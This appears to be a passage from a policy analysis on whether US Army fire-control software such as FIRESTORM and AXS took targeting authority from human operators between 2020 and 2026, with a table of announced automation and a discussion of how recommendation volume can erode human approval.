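|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ranking targets, choosing a weapon, passing on the order, turning vehicle guns | One or two | Gap; about eight satellite runs a day in total | Waited for approval | FIRESTORM ranked targets; source of its priorities unclear |
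| 2021 | Planned: more factors and about 20 linked systems, but no part in direct fire | Gap | Gap | Approval required, by stated Army policy | Gap; developers still asking what commanders wanted |
| 2022 | Plan to issue two sensor-to-shooter algorithms | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2023 | FIRESTORM still expected to pair weapons at brigade level and below | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2024 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
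| 2025 | AXS automated "fires execution"; Army tried an autonomous launcher | Gap | Gap | Gap | AXS kept a guidance screen |
| 2026 | Automated fire control against drones | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

The column on automated functions is nearly full, while the columns on approvals are nearly empty. This probably reflects what armies announce as well as what they do. A laboratory has reason to publicize a function it has automated, but few press officers would write about an operator who now approves twice as many recommendations per hour. Someone relying only on announcements would therefore see automation steadily increase but could not tell whether people were losing control.

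The systems also differ from year to year, starting with FIRESTORM and ending with AXS, Next Generation Command and Control and an anti-drone gun. Even in a complete table, a difference between years would not necessarily mean that policy had changed, because a brigade program that needs two approvals and a base-defense gun that needs none could both be following the same policy.

### Wider use and transferred authority

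More linked systems, allied forces and billions of dollars show that the Army wants to use this kind of software widely, but wider use doesn't in itself give the software more authority. Showing that authority moved to software requires identifying a decision that a person used to make and that software now makes.

By that test, nobody has shown that FIRESTORM gained authority after 2020. No account describes it sending an order without approval, and the best-documented change narrowed its role by withdrawing it from direct fire. The Army is not known to have given software as much authority as it planned to.

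On the contrary reading of these years, human control stayed constant or even improved while the software got better. Lieutenant General Richardson, who led the 2021 exercise, traced the project to an old communications problem. He told CSIS that a former superior had reminded him of their time in Afghanistan, when a battalion from another division joined Richardson's unit and the two could not exchange data. The superior did not want that to happen again. A project with that origin was meant to give commanders information they lacked, and its origin is little evidence of a wish to replace them.

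Small Wars Journal's *Synchronizing MDO Effects* (2025) also supports this reading, arguing that commanders lose control when data is fragmented, staffs work in isolation and fires are poorly coordinated. A commander who learns about a launcher ten minutes late, from three conflicting reports, still has full formal authority but little ability to use it. Software that combined the reports could give that commander more control, even if it also recommended the weapon.

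This is the better interpretation of the connections between systems, but it is less convincing about how information is selected. According to Graham, Colonel Rory Crooks, who directed the Army's work on long-range fires, told the Nashville meeting that modernization starts with cutting the available data down to what matters at each level of command, because each commander has a distinct mission and needs only part of the total. That reasoning is sound, but if software makes the cuts, the critics' objection to framing applies to the commander's information as well as to the choice of weapon.

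Wider use can also transfer authority to the software. An operator who gets one recommendation an hour and has two weapons to choose from can easily compare them, and will sometimes prefer the one the software didn't recommend. With 60 recommendations an hour and 20 weapons, the same operator has at most a minute for each target, or three seconds for each weapon, and will either accept nearly everything or hold up the whole unit. Accepting nearly everything would in practice let the software choose the weapons, even if the rule, the screen and the code had not changed.

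For this reason, the claim that control stayed constant needs evidence, just as the claim of drift does. The Army would have to show that it added people, or gave them better tools for comparing weapons, as fast as the number of targets grew. An unchanged policy doesn't show this, because both of those operators could work under a policy that requires approval. The published accounts of the Army's exercises since 2021 give the number of technologies much more often than the number of people approving attacks.
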